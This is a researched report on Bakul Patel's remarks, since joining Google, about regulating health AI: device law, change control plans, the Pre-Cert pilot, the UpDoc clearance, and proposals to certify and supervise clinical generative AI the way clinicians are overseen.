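# Bakul Patel's public remarks on health AI regulation after joining Google

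## Patel's FDA work and his move to Google

Bakul Patel joined Google in May 2022 as senior director of global digital health strategy and regulatory affairs, after more than 13 years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that oversees medicines and medical devices. At the FDA he led policy on digital health, which includes phone apps, wearable sensors and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. Since leaving, he has argued, mostly in slides and co-written articles, that the device rules he worked under do not suit generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

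### How software becomes a medical device

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body by something other than chemical action. In *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA applies that definition to software as it would to a scalpel. Whether software is a device therefore depends largely on its *intended use*, the medical purpose its maker states for it. An app that stores photographs of a person's skin is not a device, but it becomes one if the company sells it as a way to tell whether a mole is cancerous, even though the code may be nearly the same. Congress has also excluded certain software functions from the definition, so not all health-related software is a device.

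Since 1976, the law has sorted medical devices into three classes according to the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices are subject to general controls, class II devices may also be subject to special controls for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A device's class largely determines its *premarket review*, the FDA's assessment before it can go on sale. For example, a company with software that flags possible strokes on brain scans would send the FDA its test results and wait for authorization before selling the software to hospitals.

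Two premarket review routes matter for Patel's history. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo classification is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor. A De Novo decision can also set special controls for all later equivalent devices.

Patel's own specialty was *software as a medical device* (SaMD), software that serves a medical purpose by itself, without being part of a physical device. A program on an ordinary hospital computer that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease is SaMD. The software that drives an insulin pump is not, because it is part of the pump. SaMD also changes much faster than hardware. Makers of traditional devices may take years over a modification, while digital products may need one every month or week, a difference that Patel described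 to Al-Faruque (2022), in *Outgoing CDRH digital health chief*, an interview article in the trade publication Regulatory Focus. (CDRH is the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the part of the FDA where he worked.)

A single review before sale suits such products badly. One answer is a *total product lifecycle* (TPLC) approach, in which the regulator oversees a product from design through use and updates. For a heart-rhythm app, the FDA would examine how the company builds and tests its software, then monitor complaints, defects and accuracy after release. A narrower answer is the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which lists changes the maker may later make without a new submission. The FDA authorizes the plan together with the device. The maker of a chest X-ray tool might agree in advance that it can retrain the tool on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy stays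 above a stated minimum. Teaching the tool to look for another disease would fall outside such a plan.

### What Patel did at the FDA

When Patel announced his departure on LinkedIn on 30 April 2022, he listed the work he was proudest of, beginning with "functionality-based regulations" in the FDA's guidance on mobile medical apps. The agency would judge software by what it does rather than the hardware it runs on, so a phone would not become a medical device merely because one app on it reads an electrocardiogram.

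The SaMD concept was next on his list. Patel wrote that he had worked with international regulators to create the term, whereas Google Research's biography page, *Bakul Patel*, credits him alone with coining it. His more modest account fits how the work was done, through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national agencies try to align their rules. The forum's framework grades SaMD by how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output has in the clinical decision.

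Machine learning made the problem of updates worse, because retraining a model on new data can make a product behave differently from the version the FDA reviewed. In 2019 the agency proposed a framework for such software. Rock Health's *The current state of digital health regulation*, a podcast with Patel, came out shortly afterwards. Google calls Patel the architect of this framework, which led to the PCCP. He later complained that PCCPs, which he helped develop, do not extend to generative AI.

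The FDA then created the Digital Health Center of Excellence in 2020, according to pharmaphorum's *Google gives ex-FDA digital health head Bakul Patel strategic role*, and Patel was its founding director. The center's aims include consistent policy across digital products, closer alignment with regulators abroad and what FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* calls a "reimagined" regulatory paradigm for these technologies. In February 2022 the agency promoted him to chief digital health officer for global strategy and innovation, a post he held for about three months.

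### Pre-Cert and the powers the FDA lacked

The most ambitious of these projects was the software precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, in which the FDA evaluated software makers as organizations so that their products could face lighter review. Patel first suggested the idea at an industry conference in 2017, and the FDA launched the pilot that July. Under the proposal, a company that had earned the agency's trust could update its software without filing a new 510(k) each time.

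In September 2017 the FDA chose nine companies. RAPS, the professional society behind Regulatory Focus, listed them as Apple, Samsung, Roche, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Tidepool, Fitbit and Verily. Verily, like Google, belongs to Alphabet, and Fitbit was a Google brand by the time Patel joined Google.

FDA staff assessed each company through an "excellence appraisal" covering patient safety, product quality, cybersecurity, clinical responsibility and what the agency called a proactive culture. They tested in two ways whether a good appraisal could replace some of the paperwork in a normal submission. They went back over submissions the agency had already reviewed, and they took new De Novo submissions from volunteers and compared the ordinary review with a "mock" package built from the appraisal and a streamlined review. The mock packages did not affect the real decisions.

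Patel discussed the program's limits with Al-Faruque on 8 May 2022, after his resignation became public but before his next employer was known. He said the FDA had known from the beginning that it could not carry out Pre-Cert in full under existing law. He said it had decided to use its powers as far as they would go and hoped the program would grow into what software needed. "Moving to a continuous oversight mechanism will take additional congressional authorities," he said.

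He named several of those powers. The FDA would have to be able to use real-world evidence, meaning data from digital products in everyday use, when deciding whether to authorize them. It would have to be able to rely on a company's own appraisal when deciding whether a product goes to market, though Al-Faruque's paraphrase does not make clear whether the company would be appraising itself or the FDA would be appraising the company, as in Pre-Cert. It would also need the power to make companies report what they were learning about their products from real-world evidence. This last power is important because an agency that checks less before sale depends more on what it hears afterwards, and a company with poor results has little reason to volunteer them.

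Patel acknowledged that he did not have a complete list of the powers. He said some would have to evolve over time, and gave the meaning of "significant change" as an example, because a machine learning algorithm can change but perhaps not every change should count. He also wanted the FDA to implement the international forum's risk framework for SaMD and to use its experience with digital health beyond the device center. He said a lack of high-quality data was among the biggest hurdles for digital products, and advised companies to start by finding out whom their data represents and what its limits are.

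The pilot ended in September 2022, four months after he left, and the FDA's closing report supported much of what he had said about the law. The pilot had nine participants because federal paperwork rules require an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more parties the same questions. The agency also had to limit formal use of the approach to De Novo submissions, and it found few suitable devices. Any special controls written for a participant's device would have applied to every later equivalent, including those from companies that had never taken part. The FDA also could not require participants to provide information beyond what existing law required. They volunteered a lot of it, but in forms that were hard to compare. The agency concluded that its model was "not practical to implement" under current authorities and that a new approach would require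 legislation.

The report goes further than Patel's interview and identifies problems that new powers from Congress would not have solved by themselves. The FDA found that appraising an organization could not replace product-by-product review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the agency needed more work to determine which ones might safely rely on the appraisal alone. The design was part of the problem. Staff had not set criteria in advance because they did not want to constrain the process too early, and the early appraisals were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

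The agency still saw value in appraising how a company develops software, because the findings can apply to many of the company's products. A sound appraisal could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the remaining ones focus on clinical data and security. The agency suggested that any new scheme could operate alongside the established routes to market. A later FDA pilot, TEMPO, is more limited. A manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements for a device offered within ACCESS, a federal payment model, while real-world evidence on the device accumulates.

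### The move to Google

Patel announced his new job on LinkedIn on 16 May 2022, according to Medtech Insight's *Google Taps Former FDA Digital Health Leader*. The Regulatory Focus interview had appeared a week earlier. Google confirmed the hire to MedTech Dive and said he would report to Linda Peters, vice president of quality, regulatory and safety at Google Health. The device rules he comments on are usually ones that Google's products may have to meet.

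He had already given Al-Faruque his reasons for leaving. He felt that at the FDA "the mission was accomplished", and he wanted to guide companies toward sensible investments and help them navigate regulation. He also feared that after another six months or a year in the new post, he would be too absorbed in it to leave. He saw equity and access to care as global problems and thought he could do more about them from outside the agency.

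Patel took up the same theme in his LinkedIn announcement, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Google Health hires FDA's former digital health chief to lead global strategy*. He wrote of a "unified digital health and regulatory approach" and of using technology to reach people whom health care had long overlooked. He also hoped to identify disease before symptoms appear. He told the health news site STAT that the job would let him influence the uptake of health AI tools in developing countries as well as in the United States. Google's related work included AI that reads retinal scans for diabetic eye disease and research on recording heart sounds with a phone's microphone.

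Google had been recruiting from government for some time. Fierce Healthcare pointed to Karen DeSalvo, a former Obama administration official, and Vindell Washington, a former national coordinator for health IT. Verily had hired Amy Abernethy, a former FDA principal deputy commissioner.

### What he has said since, and in what form

Few spoken remarks by Patel on AI regulation can be found from the years after he joined Google. Those from his time at the FDA are easier to find. He appeared on the Rock Health podcast and the FDA's own program, FDA Insight. In The AI Health Podcast's *The FDA's Bakul Patel on Regulating AI Medical Devices* (2021), he discussed how the agency approves AI systems and how it was trying to keep up with the market.

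Two of Patel's public sessions since joining Google stand out. In April 2023 he joined Monique Smith of RockHealth.org on a panel about regulators and responsible health AI, moderated by the investor Chrissy Farr and available on video in Fortune's *Brainstorm Health 2023* (2023). On 14 October 2025 he gave a keynote and had a fireside chat with Vincent Liu, Kaiser Permanente's chief data officer, at a Washington forum on trust in medical AI, Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy's *The trust imperative* (2025). No transcript of either session has been found, so they show what subjects he was asked to address but little about the positions he took.

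His slides are more informative. The National Institute of Health Sciences in Japan hosts two decks under his name, although both carry the footer "Confidential and Proprietary". The earlier one, Google's *Regulating AI/ML-SaMD in the US* (2024), covers the FDA's history with software, then PCCPs and the regulation of generative AI, and its outline ends with "a different way to regulate". Patel (2025), in *Approaches for AI/GenAI in Healthcare*, maps uses of AI across the course of care, from wearable devices and lab tests to surgery and rehabilitation. The decks are good evidence of the case he meant to present but, because slides are abbreviated, not of the words he used. The 2024 deck also bears Google's name, so a line in it may express the company's thinking as much as his own.

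The research papers on his Google page are joint work, and most do not argue about policy. *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 with Dillon Obika, Christopher Kelly and others, comes close. It uses MedLM, Google's family of medical language models, as its example and proposes using existing standards and guidance while developing new methods for the risks particular to language models. This position is milder than the one in his writing on clinical oversight. A 2025 paper in *Nature*, written with a large team, describes a smartwatch algorithm that detects loss of pulse.

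The same page lists several technical disclosures, which are short descriptions of inventions, and some are surprisingly close to his old concerns. In one, an AI agent poses as a user and questions a medical chatbot, a second agent grades the answers against a rubric, and a third studies the failures to create harder test users. Another describes software that tests a copy of a live product for compliance problems while monitoring the product itself. Both are engineering versions of the continuous oversight he had wanted at the FDA, except that the company runs the checks, and neither is a statement about what the law should require.

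The main source for Patel's views on health AI regulation since he joined Google is his writing with David Blumenthal of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Their writing includes a Viewpoint article in *JAMA Health Forum* that proposes overseeing clinical generative AI (generative AI used in patient care) much as society oversees clinicians. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) covers the article.

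## Why he says device rules do not fit generative AI

Patel's most technical account of the problem is the Google deck *Regulating AI/ML-SaMD in the US*, which he almost certainly prepared for a forum in Tokyo on 10 February 2025. Its cover is dated 12 July 2024, but the slides cite an FDA paper from that November and web pages last visited on 25 January 2025. The program from Japan's health ministry, *SaMD産学官連携サブフォーラム2025* (MHLW, 2025), lists a 20-minute online talk by Patel on US regulation of AI-based SaMD. The institute that hosts his deck also hosts the slides of the previous speaker, a reviewer at Japan's device regulator, and they give the same forum and date (Koike, 2025, *AI活用医療機器の承認審査における論点*). The organizers offered no on-demand video, according to a trade notice (iryoken.co.jp, 2025, *SaMD産学官連携サブフォーラム2025、SaMDの産学官連携を推進*).

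Much of Patel's deck comes from other sources, including its main example, which is from FDA guidance. He cites no outside source for the two slides most relevant here, a comparison of predictive and generative AI and a list of the limits of PCCPs, so those are the most likely to reflect his own thinking or Google's.

### Predictive and generative AI

Patel describes predictive AI as carrying out one specific task. Its developers define the form of the output in advance, and its purpose is clear, as are the patients and medical conditions it is meant for. His example is image recognition in radiology. A program that looks for bleeding on head scans may miss a bleed, but it will not give advice about blood pressure tablets.

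Generative AI can produce output that nobody could have directly predicted, and its intended purpose can be much broader. His example is an application built on a large language model and trained on clinical and health data.

The difference matters because much of device law depends on intended use. Reviewers need to know what a product is for before they can decide how risky it is or what evidence to ask for. They can test the head-scan program by comparing its answers with those of expert radiologists and counting the errors. No single test of that kind covers a model that might be used both to summarize a record and to suggest a diagnosis.

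Another slide, adapted from a *JAMA* article by Patel's Google colleagues Michael Howell, Greg Corrado and Karen DeSalvo, describes a second difficulty. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many possible tasks, can take on a new task without retraining. Someone can ask the same model to write a note for a specialist or for a patient's mother and get very different results. The rules on device changes assume that a company alters its product and then checks the altered version, but a foundation model's behavior can change while the software stays the same.

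Patel writes that the purpose of generative AI "can be" broad, which allows for exceptions. His argument is much weaker when a company puts a language model inside a product with a single narrow purpose.

### Four limits of change plans

Patel lists four limits of PCCPs, the plans that let a company make agreed changes without a new submission. Some of these limits matter much more than others.

The most serious problem is the scope of the changes. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are generally unsuitable for changes that introduce new risks, alter the intended purpose or add new types of data. In an earlier slide, Patel gives examples of changes a plan can cover, such as getting the same input data from a new source or adding a new user interface, and changes it cannot, such as adding a new clinically relevant type of input or significantly changing the software's architecture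 or alarms.

Part of this limit is in the statute. Congress clarified the FDA's authority over PCCPs in 2022. At a public meeting in November 2024, the agency's Jessica Paulsen explained that under this provision, changes made through a plan must keep the device within its intended use, according to the FDA transcript. The FDA could loosen its guidance on data types, but it could not let a plan add a new medical use.

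Patel's point about the number of changes is less firm, because he is citing a recommendation to include only a limited number of modifications, and the FDA can revise a recommendation. Still, a short list would suit a language model badly if its supplier released a new version every few months and each version behaved differently on hundreds of tasks.

He also writes that the FDA has limited capability to assess systems that keep learning after release. Paulsen's talk supports this claim. She said the agency had not authorized any adaptive AI device, and she asked how specific a plan for one could be and what limits could be set on its automatic updates. But this is an old problem with machine learning, and a company selling a generative product can often avoid it by freezing the model. That is harder if the company rents its model from a supplier that keeps updating it.

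Finally, Patel warns that a PCCP can make a submission more complex and prolong its review. A company may accept these drawbacks to avoid several later submissions. They apply to a chest X-ray tool as much as to a chatbot, so they add little to his case that device rules do not fit generative AI.

### A skin-lesion tool and a language model

The deck's example shows a PCCP working well. A company sells software that helps primary care providers diagnose skin lesions by measuring features such as color and growth from images. The company validated the software with one camera and now wants it to run on smartphones and tablets.

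Paulsen described the three parts of a PCCP, and the example fits them. The *description of modifications* says that the software may run on general-purpose devices whose cameras meet stated minimum specifications. The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will test the new version and the minimum performance it must reach. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks, such as the chance that a phone takes worse pictures in poor light. The phone version still does the same job for the same users, and if it passes, the company can release it without going back to the FDA.

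Suppose instead that the company sells a language model that uses the same photographs to draft a description of the lesion for the doctor's notes. After a year, the company wants it to recommend treatment as well. Its engineers may not have to retrain the model, because a new instruction might be enough. Technically, this could be a smaller change than the move to smartphones.

Legally, the change is much larger, because recommending treatment is a new medical purpose. The PCCP cannot cover it, however good the recommendations are. The old test protocol would not help either, since accuracy in describing a mole's color is weak evidence that a model will recommend removal in the right cases. The company would have to make a new submission with new evidence.

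The problem is harder still when the company changes nothing, but a doctor asks the model what to prescribe and it answers. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does not help here because it covers only changes by the manufacturer. The patient's protection depends on whatever the company built in at the start to stop the model from answering, such as a filter or a fixed menu of requests.

Congress limited PCCPs to changes within a device's intended use because a new use needs its own evidence. That limit is not a defect, since a company that wants to give treatment advice should have to show that the advice is good. Patel's objection is strongest for a product sold on its ability to do many clinical tasks, because the company will never finish submitting if every task needs a separate submission.

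### The FDA's case for keeping the device framework

The FDA set out its own view at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, on 20 and 21 November 2024. Staff prepared a briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), for discussion and not as policy. They started from existing law, under which a generative product that meets the definition of a device is regulated as one. They wrote that the agency should match its oversight to the product's risk, as it does for other devices.

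The staff agreed with much of the analysis that Patel would present in Tokyo, and his slide on the FDA's difficulties with generative AI cites their paper. One of their examples was software that summarizes a patient's conversation with a clinician. If the model invents a detail, the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit, and the record-keeping tool would then be diagnosing the patient. They also considered an app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs, which the agency would normally leave alone as low risk. A generative version might also recommend a different combination.

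The staff would require companies to control the model well enough to keep the product within its stated use. They added that generative AI may sometimes be the wrong tool. Companies would also have to describe the underlying foundation model, including its training methods and data where they could get that information. This may be difficult when another company owns the model, but the staff compared it to the existing rule for off-the-shelf software, under which a device maker that uses someone else's program remains responsible for the device's safety.

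The 510(k) route rests on equivalence to a device already on sale. In the briefing paper, staff thought a generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from an older, non-generative one, even if both had the same intended use. The company might then need a De Novo classification. Paulsen saw an advantage in this because the classification can come with special controls. She pointed to Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses health records and lab results to assess a patient's risk of sepsis. Its De Novo controls require a plan for managing performance after sale, and she suggested that generative devices might need something similar.

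Testing was a harder problem. The staff wrote that it is "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a model that accepts free text, especially since a small change in wording can alter the answer. Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA research division, described three ways of evaluating such models to the committee, according to the FDA transcript of the first day. Standard test sets allow direct comparisons, but developers can tune a model to the test. Expert reviewers can spot clinically serious mistakes, such as confusing left and right, but they are expensive and often disagree. A second model can check the output cheaply and at scale, but it may share the first model's faults.

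No test before sale will be complete, so the FDA's approach relies heavily on monitoring afterwards. The strongest criticism of that reliance came from the FDA's own commissioner, Robert Califf, who told the committee he did not believe that any health system in the United States could validate an AI algorithm once it was in clinical use. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health also objected to the evidence before sale, saying that the public data behind the first sepsis algorithm to get through De Novo came from a retrospective analysis and contained no meaningful clinical outcomes. He wanted the FDA to have more power over evidence from both before and after sale, and hospitals to have a legal duty to test and monitor AI locally.

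A month earlier, Califf had set out the agency's position in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine* (*JAMA*, 2024), written with Haider Warraich and Troy Tazbaz, then head of the digital health center that Patel had founded. They argued that lifecycle management, with repeated local checks on performance, should be central to health AI, and that large language models need special mechanisms of evaluation. They and Patel therefore agreed that the old tools were not enough, but disagreed over whether to extend the device framework or, as Patel's closing slides propose, to oversee these systems more like clinicians.

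Ong and colleagues propose an alternative in *Regulatory science innovation for generative AI and large language models in health and medicine* (2025). They argue that unpredictable outputs and broad functions strain the whole total product lifecycle (TPLC) approach. They recommend adaptive policies, international research on how to regulate, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies and regulators try out products and rules under supervision. Their remedy is less definite than Patel's, but it does not treat the software as a kind of clinician or depend on comparing a model to a doctor.

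### The UpDoc clearance

In November 2024, Paulsen told the committee that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device. On 25 June 2026, *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform* (UpDoc, 2026) described the small company's product as the first cleared SaMD to use patient-facing large language models. The FDA had cleared it in a letter dated 23 December 2025 (FDA, 2025).

UpDoc is available only on prescription and helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician first enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms by typing or talking to the app, and software in the cloud works out the next dose from the clinician's plan. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not mention, the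 system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose, according to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. The FDA's public documents mention a "Conversation Service" but never a language model, so the claim that this is the first patient-facing LLM the agency has cleared rests on the company's account. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) also attributes the claim to UpDoc.

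UpDoc took the 510(k) route, which FDA staff had thought generative products might struggle to use. It compared itself with d-Nav, an existing insulin dose calculator in which patients enter their data on a keypad. The FDA accepted the comparison without clinical testing. The company supplied software and cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but the public documents do not show how anyone tested the conversation itself.

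The FDA also authorized a PCCP, so UpDoc is a useful check on Patel's list. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives 14 examples of permitted changes, including new insulin products, Spanish and Mandarin versions, and new ways to import glucose readings. That number is fairly generous, and the whole review took 85 days, so neither the limit on the number of changes nor the added complexity obviously harmed the company.

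UpDoc's plan still limits the scope of changes. Every change must preserve the fixed dosing logic and leave the core clinical decisions alone, and a major change in intended use needs a new submission. The plan lets UpDoc alter almost everything around the language model, the part Patel was worried about, but none of the listed changes covers a new or retrained model.

UpDoc refutes the broadest version of his argument, that device rules cannot accommodate generative AI at all. They can if a company gives the model a small task and leaves the medical decision to a clinician's plan and a calculator. UpDoc is much weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because it got through review by keeping the model's role narrow. A company selling a model for diagnosis across many fields of medicine could hardly cite an insulin calculator as an equivalent device. In their 2024 paper, FDA staff expected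 such a product to need De Novo classification or full premarket approval, along with kinds of evidence that did not yet exist.

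## The proposal to oversee clinical AI like a clinician

Patel and David Blumenthal set out their alternative to device review in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, and developed it further in the *JAMA Health Forum* Viewpoint that Craven reported on in March 2026. They model it on how society oversees doctors. A new doctor trains, passes exams, treats patients under supervision and then practices under a broad license, with some oversight from boards and employers. She doesn't have to prove in advance that she can handle every patient. Patel and Blumenthal want a similar sequence for clinical generative AI, since no review before sale could cover every conversation it might have.

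In the Viewpoint, they describe such AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". They want it to meet the standards that human clinicians must meet on the way to independent practice, though they do not treat physician certification as a "literal blueprint".

### The six steps

The last main slide of Google's deck for Tokyo lists six steps, with only a few words on each. A hypothetical example can illustrate what they might involve. A company has an assistant that answers patients' questions about their blood pressure medicines.

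The first step is specialized training in clinical practice. The company further trains a general-purpose language model on drug interactions, pharmacists' consultations and cases in which the right answer is to call a doctor. Patel and Blumenthal do not seem to expect AI companies to do this alone. They write that organizations with both the medical and technical competence to train these tools still need to emerge.

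The assistant then takes the relevant clinical exams, for which the Viewpoint suggests using the traditional certification exams that people take. For example, the assistant might have to identify the likely cause when a 70-year-old woman's blood pressure has risen since she started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee.

The next stage is supervised use, which the Viewpoint compares to residency, when new doctors treat patients under senior ones. A pharmacist reads each of the assistant's answers before the patient sees it. If she rarely changes the answers about missed doses, the clinic might let the assistant send those directly while she keeps checking any advice to stop a drug. This supervision tests the assistant, but unlike a resident, the assistant learns from the pharmacist's corrections only if someone collects them and retrains the model on them.

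The fourth step is to update, retest and reevaluate the assistant regularly. It would retake its exams when treatment guidelines change or the supplier releases a new version of the model. This step would help most with the problem Patel sees in predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), because a broad certificate could presumably cover new tasks that a PCCP cannot.

The company would also report to the authorities on quality of care, for example on how many patients became faint after following the assistant's advice. This would be difficult because the company knows what the assistant wrote but usually not what happened to the patient. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Both would have to be created before the company's reports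 could be very informative.

Finally, the evaluation results would be public, so that a clinic could compare assistants before choosing one. This goes further than the oversight of doctors, whose exam scores patients do not normally see. Craven's account of the 2026 Viewpoint covers the first four steps but does not mention reporting or publication, so the slide is the better evidence for those two.

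### Who would certify, and with what force

Patel and Blumenthal leave open who would run this system. It could be the FDA or a new public-private national review board with the authority to certify clinical generative AI and revoke that certification. They suggest public-private partnerships to pay for the plan, which they say first needs a great deal of research and development.

Their language about the law has shifted from regulation to oversight. In 2024 the proposal was to "regulate them less like devices and more like clinicians", which Patel's slide quotes. The deck's outline also includes "a different way to regulate". But the slide's heading is "Considering a different way to regulate systematically oversee GenAI", which looks as if someone meant to replace "regulate" but left it in. If so, the change was under way by the Tokyo talk in February 2025. In the 2026 Viewpoint it is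 explicit: "This is not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism."

Without a new law, the oversight mechanism would have little legal force. A private board could certify the blood pressure assistant, but the FDA could still treat it as a device that needs review. A company that ignored the board could keep selling. Congress could exempt certified products from device review and ban uncertified ones, but that would be a regulatory scheme in the ordinary sense. So would certification by the FDA, which the authors list as an option. Existing law had already limited the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, an earlier attempt at continuing oversight.

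A certificate can still have influence without legal force. American doctors need a state license by law. Specialty board certification is voluntary, but many hospitals and insurers insist on it, and they could refuse uncertified AI in the same way. This is probably the most charitable reading of "oversight mechanism", and it might work quite well in hospitals. It would do much less for someone who asks a chatbot about her pills at home, because no hospital or insurer influences which product she uses there.

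### Licensing plans that rely on law

Other researchers have used the same analogy to propose an actual license, with legal force. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a 2025 *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Ateev Mehrotra, begins with the Healthy Technology Act, a bill that would let AI prescribe medicines without human sign-off. They model their proposed license on the physician assistant or nurse practitioner, who works under a doctor's supervision or in collaboration with one, rather than on the fully independent physician.

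*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes a scheme in which the developer would apply for a core license for the base model and define the competencies the model needs. The model would take AI board exams and then serve an AI "residency" in an accredited health system. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reproduces the rest of the scheme in a table. The license would state which functions the AI may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would then decide which of those functions to allow on its wards, and could switch the model off if its results fell below a threshold. The model would retake updated tests every year. Boards could put it on probation, demand a patch or revoke the license, and a public database would list the models they had disciplined.

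State medical boards would do much of this work. They could handle continuing oversight and discipline, while the FDA kept its role before a product goes on sale, which would spare developers from applying to 50 licensing authorities. A federal body would harmonize the boards' standards. Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal digital licensing board oversee the whole framework.

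The state role looks like the weakest part of the plan. It makes sense for a local board to investigate a doctor, because she works in one place, but the blood pressure assistant would be the same software in every state, and Ohio might suspend it while Indiana left it running. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) raised a different doubt in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the article. They thought medical boards were well placed to license people but were unsure whether anyone could develop a similar system with enough expertise in AI. They also expected some central regulation to still be necessary, because somebody has to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it.

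Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a smaller role for the states in an April 2026 *JAMA* article. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman said he would steer states away from certifying clinical competence and toward matters such as supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. His team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certificates would bind the states. Their entry test is also more precise than anything on Patel's slide. An AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant board exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The license would cover a defined scope in a particular setting and last one or two years.

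Bergman also said that an executive order cannot override state law on its own, which is why his team is asking for a statute. Patel and Blumenthal avoid the dispute over state law by calling their plan something other than regulation, but they also give up the most obvious way to enforce it.

### The clinician who checks every answer

Chevon Rariy, chief clinical innovation officer at Visana Health and a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, welcomed the Viewpoint. She told Craven that it reflected "an important shift" in thinking about AI in clinical care, and that continuous evaluation may ultimately be necessary. She wanted validation to reach beyond academic medical centers to community clinics, virtual care and patients' homes. She also warned that gaps and biases in past medical research could lead poorly designed AI to worsen existing inequities.

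Her sharpest point is that clinicians are already burned out, and that asking them to audit every output, bias and inaccuracy is "not realistic or sustainable long term". If the blood pressure assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each one, checking one day's answers takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. Few clinics would want an assistant that needs that much checking.

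The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all still recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). But this review is hard to do well. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes how language models tend to present a diagnosis or plan in confident terms without showing how certain it is or what alternatives were considered. A tired pharmacist therefore has little indication of which answers need closer checking.

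A sensible compromise is to check riskier work more closely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends auditing administrative work afterward and setting stronger controls in advance for diagnosis and treatment. The clinic could check a sample of the assistant's answers about missed doses and review every suggestion to stop a drug. This fits the residency model, in which senior doctors gradually check less. But it works only if the clinic can tell risky questions from routine ones, and a patient who asks about a missed dose may mention chest pain in the next sentence.

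### Whether exams and supervision predict safe practice

The whole proposal depends on this question. An exam for human doctors tests some skills only indirectly. Someone who can explain a drug interaction on paper has usually also learned to ask what else the patient is taking, because the same training taught her both. A language model may be able to explain how ibuprofen affects blood pressure and still fail to ask the woman with the sore knee whether she takes ibuprofen.

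*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, October 2026) reports a study in *Nature* in which Google's health agent beat the company's Gemini model on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. An earlier preprint, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), appears to describe the same agent. The preprint's agent combines three AI agents (a data analyst, a medical expert and a health coach) and draws on medical records and data from wearable devices. Xu and Heydari (2025) stress in *The anatomy of a personal health agent* that it is a research prototype, not a product.

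The preprint reports a test of the medical expert on more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions in cardiology, endocrinology, sleep medicine and fitness. The expert got 83.6% right, compared with 81.8% for the Gemini model it was built on. Both systems then wrote health summaries for 30 people from their questionnaires, lab results and wearable data, and five physicians judged the summaries without knowing which system had written them. They rated 65% of the agent's summaries as useful or very useful, and 30% of Gemini's. A certifying board that looked only at the exam would have seen little difference between the systems and missed the large difference on a task much closer to practice.

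Heydari and colleagues described the physicians' view of the agent's safety as highly favorable. If the 17% in the *Nature* study comes from the same ratings, about one summary in six had a safety gap, and a clinic would probably not call that highly favorable. The mismatch between exam and practice is a more lasting result than the exact percentages, which are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026 because the sample was small and the models belong to an older generation.

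Better exams might narrow this gap. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The results support Patel and Blumenthal in one respect, because this kind of exam tests whether the AI asks the right questions, and the AI did far better than the doctors. But the strongest systems would now clear a pass mark set at the human level, and a diagnostic score does not show how dangerous the remaining wrong answers were, which a board would need to know.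 *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes research by another group, reported the same month, in which even advanced language models fell short on key measures of medical safety and trustworthiness.

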